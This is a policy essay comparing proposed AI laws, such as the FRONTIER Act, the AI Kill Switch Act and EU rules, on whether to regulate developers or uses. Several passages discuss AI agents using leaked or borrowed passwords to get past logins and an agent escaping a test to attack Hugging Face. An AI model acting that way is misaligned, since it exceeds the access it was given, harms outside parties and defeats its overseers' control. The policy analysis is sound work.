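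In case B, the law would have required nothing of the kitchen fitter, whose rented agent used a leaked password to get the prices she had asked for. The developer would have had to test what its agents do at a login page they have no right to pass, if the auditor or regulator thought this worth testing. If some agents tried leaked passwords, the developer would have had to report it, and a stricter law could have made the developer retrain them before sale. The law would put the duty on the company that can change the agent's behaviour, but it would not compensate the supplier. Ball and Ramakrishnan also have much larger dangers in mind than a stolen price list. The best argument for including case B in the tests is that the same tendency could do far more damage in an agent with access to a bank's systems.

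Case E fits the proposal less well. The developer could have tested how an agent behaves when it works for many people at once, and built it not to use one member's password for another member's errand. But it didn't know that the cooperative's committee had written vague instructions two years earlier, or that a member had lent the agent his login. The cooperative knew both things, but it spends nothing on AI research. A law on developers would therefore need to be paired with rules for whoever runs the agent, such as the duties in Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act.

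### What legislators have chosen

By early December 2026, American and European lawmakers had mostly chosen to regulate models, companies or both. None of the six measures below is triggered by a harmful use.

| Measure | Trigger | Kind of trigger | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (U.S. bill) | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending | Mixture of model and company | Published safety framework, audits, incident reports | Referred to two House committees in July 2026 |
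| AI Kill Switch Act (U.S. bill) | Dollar thresholds, including a model's past revenue | Mixture of model and company | Ability to shut down a model or cut off customers | Introduced in the House in summer 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developing frontier models | Model, at least | Safety duties for frontier developers | State law, which the FRONTIER Act would replace with federal rules |
| New York's RAISE Act | Being a large developer of frontier models | Mixture of model and company | Published safety framework, incident reports | State law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
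| EU rules for general-purpose models | Supplying such a model; stricter duties generally start above 10^25 operations | Model | Documentation; for the most powerful models, risk assessment and incident reports | In application since August 2025 |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Company | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Agreed in September 2026; voluntary |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. OpenAI had admitted two days earlier that its agents were behind the attack. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original training, towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. That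 settles one of the disputes over how to measure training, but a small model such as o1-mini would probably still fall below the threshold.

Most of the duties also depend on the company's size. According to PolicyRisk, a company counts as a "large frontier developer" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates earned over $50 million and spent $1 billion or more on developing AI. This spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in earnings and $10 billion in spending.

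The sponsors' June discussion draft instead covered frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. That draft would not have covered a laboratory that spends billions before it has much to sell. The July bill would cover such a laboratory once it had earned $50 million. Ng's proposal to regulate by reach has the same gap as the June draft, since a laboratory with few customers reaches few people.

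According to BillTrack50, large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, submit to an independent audit every year, and report on new or substantially modified models before deploying them. They would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, adds that the bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The internal-use reports matter for case D because they would cover systems that no customer has used.

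It is less clear that the bill would apply to harm on the scale of case D. BillTrack50 lists evading control and cyberattacks without human oversight among the dangers the bill covers, which fairly describes what happened in July. But the bill is about catastrophes, and Hugging Face lost only credentials and a limited amount of data. The June draft counted "loss of control" as a critical safety incident. Similar wording might have required OpenAI to report the attack afterwards, though it would be harder to apply to a stolen price list.

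Very large developers would also have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough and whether the company follows them. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model of licensed verifiers, likes it because the verifiers can improve their tests without waiting for Congress. But Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, complains that the bill does not require companies to bring catastrophic risk below any set level, though he says he had not yet read it in full. According to Trahan's summary, the verifiers would assess whether very large developers achieve "acceptable levels" of protection. This partly answers Zvi's complaint, although someone still has to decide what is acceptable.

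The AI Kill Switch Act is much simpler. The bill, sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require covered companies to be able to stop running a model or cut off its customers, on request or in a crisis. Zvi supports the bill but objects that its coverage depends on revenue a model has already earned, so it would not cover a new model on the day of its release. By the same logic, it would not cover an unreleased model like the one that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. He expects the sponsors to fix this. Even then, a company would have to notice an attack before it could switch anything off.

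The EU already has binding rules, but they fit this kind of incident badly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that legislators defined a "serious incident" with AI systems in mind and did not adapt the definition when they added rules for models. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI considers only the last of these plausible for the attack on Hugging Face. For case D to qualify, copying a price list would have to count as serious harm to property.

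The White House accord covers companies directly, but only those that agreed to it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A month earlier, he argued more generally in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. His objection to the accord would apply equally to a statute that required a company to write a safety plan but let it decide what went in.

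The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) views the accord more favorably, calling it a useful start. The editorial attributes the recent incidents to flaws in oversight and engineering that companies can reduce with known security practices. Yet it also calls on Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous abilities and safety incidents, and to clarify who is liable when outsiders are harmed. David Hoffman, a professor at Duke, likewise sees the attack on Hugging Face as a failure of governance, not as a "rogue AI" moment. He concludes that the testing of advanced AI needs outside oversight, according to Cahoon and Sparacino (2026), in *AI Governance*. Blaming the company instead of the machine is therefore compatible with regulating the company. Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) covers a November discussion at Harvard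 Law School's Rappaport Forum, which began with the attack and considered how government should respond.

### Uses for the states, development for Congress

American legislators also disagree about whether Congress or the states should make these rules, and "regulate uses, not models" is part of that dispute too. a16z argues that harmful uses should be left to the states and model development to Congress, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states.

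Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, used cars to illustrate this on the firm's podcast. California may set its own speed limits, he said, but there would be "nationwide chaos" if it could redesign the engine of every car. California has set its own emission standards for decades, which affects how manufacturers design engines, and other states have adopted them. This weakens his prediction of chaos. But California did so with permission under a federal statute, which supports his view that Congress has the last word.

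State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*. Frazier himself thinks the vast majority of bills are narrow and deal with local matters. The firm's complaint is really about the few that govern developers, including SB 53, the safety law California passed a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

Under this division, if Congress does nothing, states would regulate uses and nobody would regulate development, which was the slogan's original aim. Perault said in the same conversation that a state's powers are the same whether or not Congress has acted. He may be right about the constitutional law, and a16z does want Congress to legislate, but until it does, the division favours companies that would rather have no rules on development.

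Obernolte and Trahan's June draft takes a similar approach. For three years, it would override state laws on how companies build models, including what a developer does before deployment. It would leave alone state rules on use and general laws on consumer protection and civil rights. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the override drew more opposition than any other provision. The FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors split off from the draft, would also turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules, according to Trahan's office.

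An agent makes that line harder to draw. In case D, the theft happens before deployment but harms a supplier who may be in another state. A state could still apply its ordinary negligence law, but under the June draft it probably couldn't tell developers how to run their tests. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, falls on both sides of the line because it covers people who developed a system as well as people who used it.

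Zvi worries that the FRONTIER Act would permanently displace the states and leave enforcement to a Commerce Department official who might not want to enforce anything. According to Trahan's summary, the act would let state attorneys general opt in and seek penalties, which gives the states more of a role than Zvi suggests. But the states would be enforcing Congress's standards and could not write stricter ones.

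Opposition to overriding state law also comes from the right. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. They will take over the House Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that received the bill, and Frank Pallone is likely to chair it, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), and bills not passed by then expire.

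It is still unclear what the Democrats will do about AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the states may move faster, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments. Eventually, a16z may prefer a federal law with some rules on development to waiting.

### Cost, startups and incumbents

A high spending threshold answers much of the cost premise because it spares startups. Suppose testing, audits and reports cost $5 million a year. That is 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget, but half the budget of a startup that spends $10 million. SB 1047's original threshold counted only computation, so a startup might eventually have had to pay as training became cheaper. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, the startup pays nothing until it spends $1 billion. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make a similar case. Scott Franklin,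 a Florida Republican, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Startups could still suffer indirectly, since many build their products on a large developer's model, and audits could delay its release or raise its price. The $5 million is also an invented figure, and a nuclear-style licence would cost far more than an annual report. Ng's fear that society would lose useful products along with dangerous ones is strongest as an objection to the strictest duties, and weak as an objection to requiring companies to tell the government what they have already found in their own tests.

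LeCun and Ng have also warned that large companies use regulation to keep out rivals. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, cites a report that OpenAI's lobbyists support regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act, which fits their warning. But a law that burdens only the largest companies is a strange way to keep out rivals, because small competitors can ignore it until they have grown enough to challenge those companies.

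The newsletter Amuse on X worries most about the verifiers. If only three firms qualified and each had a nine-month waiting list, a company that already had a verifier would have a large advantage over one still looking. It concedes that under the bill a federal watchdog would examine the market for verifiers every year, and that only very large developers would need one. Fathom expects verifiers to compete, but it has promoted this system for years. Neither prediction can be tested until the Commerce Department licenses some verifiers.

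A company just below the threshold would have a reason to stay there, or to divide its research between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks in banking, labour and bankruptcy law by treating companies under common control as one. So few firms spend close to $1 billion on AI that a sudden split would be easy to notice. The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates together to prevent this kind of evasion.

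### Dangerous agents below the threshold

The weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan take most seriously is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models. If the cost of building an equally skilled agent fell by two thirds every year, an agent that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years. Its developer would then be far below the threshold, even though the agent could break into the same systems. Officials may not be able to extend the FRONTIER Act to cover such agents. PolicyRisk says they could raise the act's spending and revenue thresholds, so lowering them would presumably take another act of Congress.

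Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer. A law on who may possess powerful models might be necessary in such a world, but it would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between governments. They are more confident about strengthening hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against attack. They also maintain that the largest developers would still need separate rules, because new dangers are likely to appear there first. The incidents of 2026 support this, since the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but those are also the companies whose records people have searched.

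Open-weight models are a problem even when a large company makes them, because the company can't switch off the copies that other people run. The Kill Switch Act doesn't cover those copies, since it applies only to models that a company hosts. Zvi thinks legislators must choose, because a law can't let anyone publish any model and also prevent the catastrophes that a published model might cause. If they restrict publication, LeCun's objection about open research applies in full. The developer may also be in China, where an American threshold on company spending would be hard to enforce.

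Making companies pay damages would not require a threshold. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that AI companies should be liable much as the keepers of wild animals are. If a tiger escapes and injures a neighbour, its keeper has to pay, however carefully he built the cage. Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that without such a rule, a victim would have to prove what counts as reasonable care in training and containing such a model, while the developer holds most of the evidence.

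He is writing about frontier companies, but a legislature could apply the rule to any developer whose agent escapes from a test. The rule would then cover case D whether the developer was OpenAI or a firm of ten people, though the small firm might be unable to pay for the damage. Ball and Leicht fear that this kind of strict liability would paralyse deployment, but a developer testing its own agent is not deploying it.
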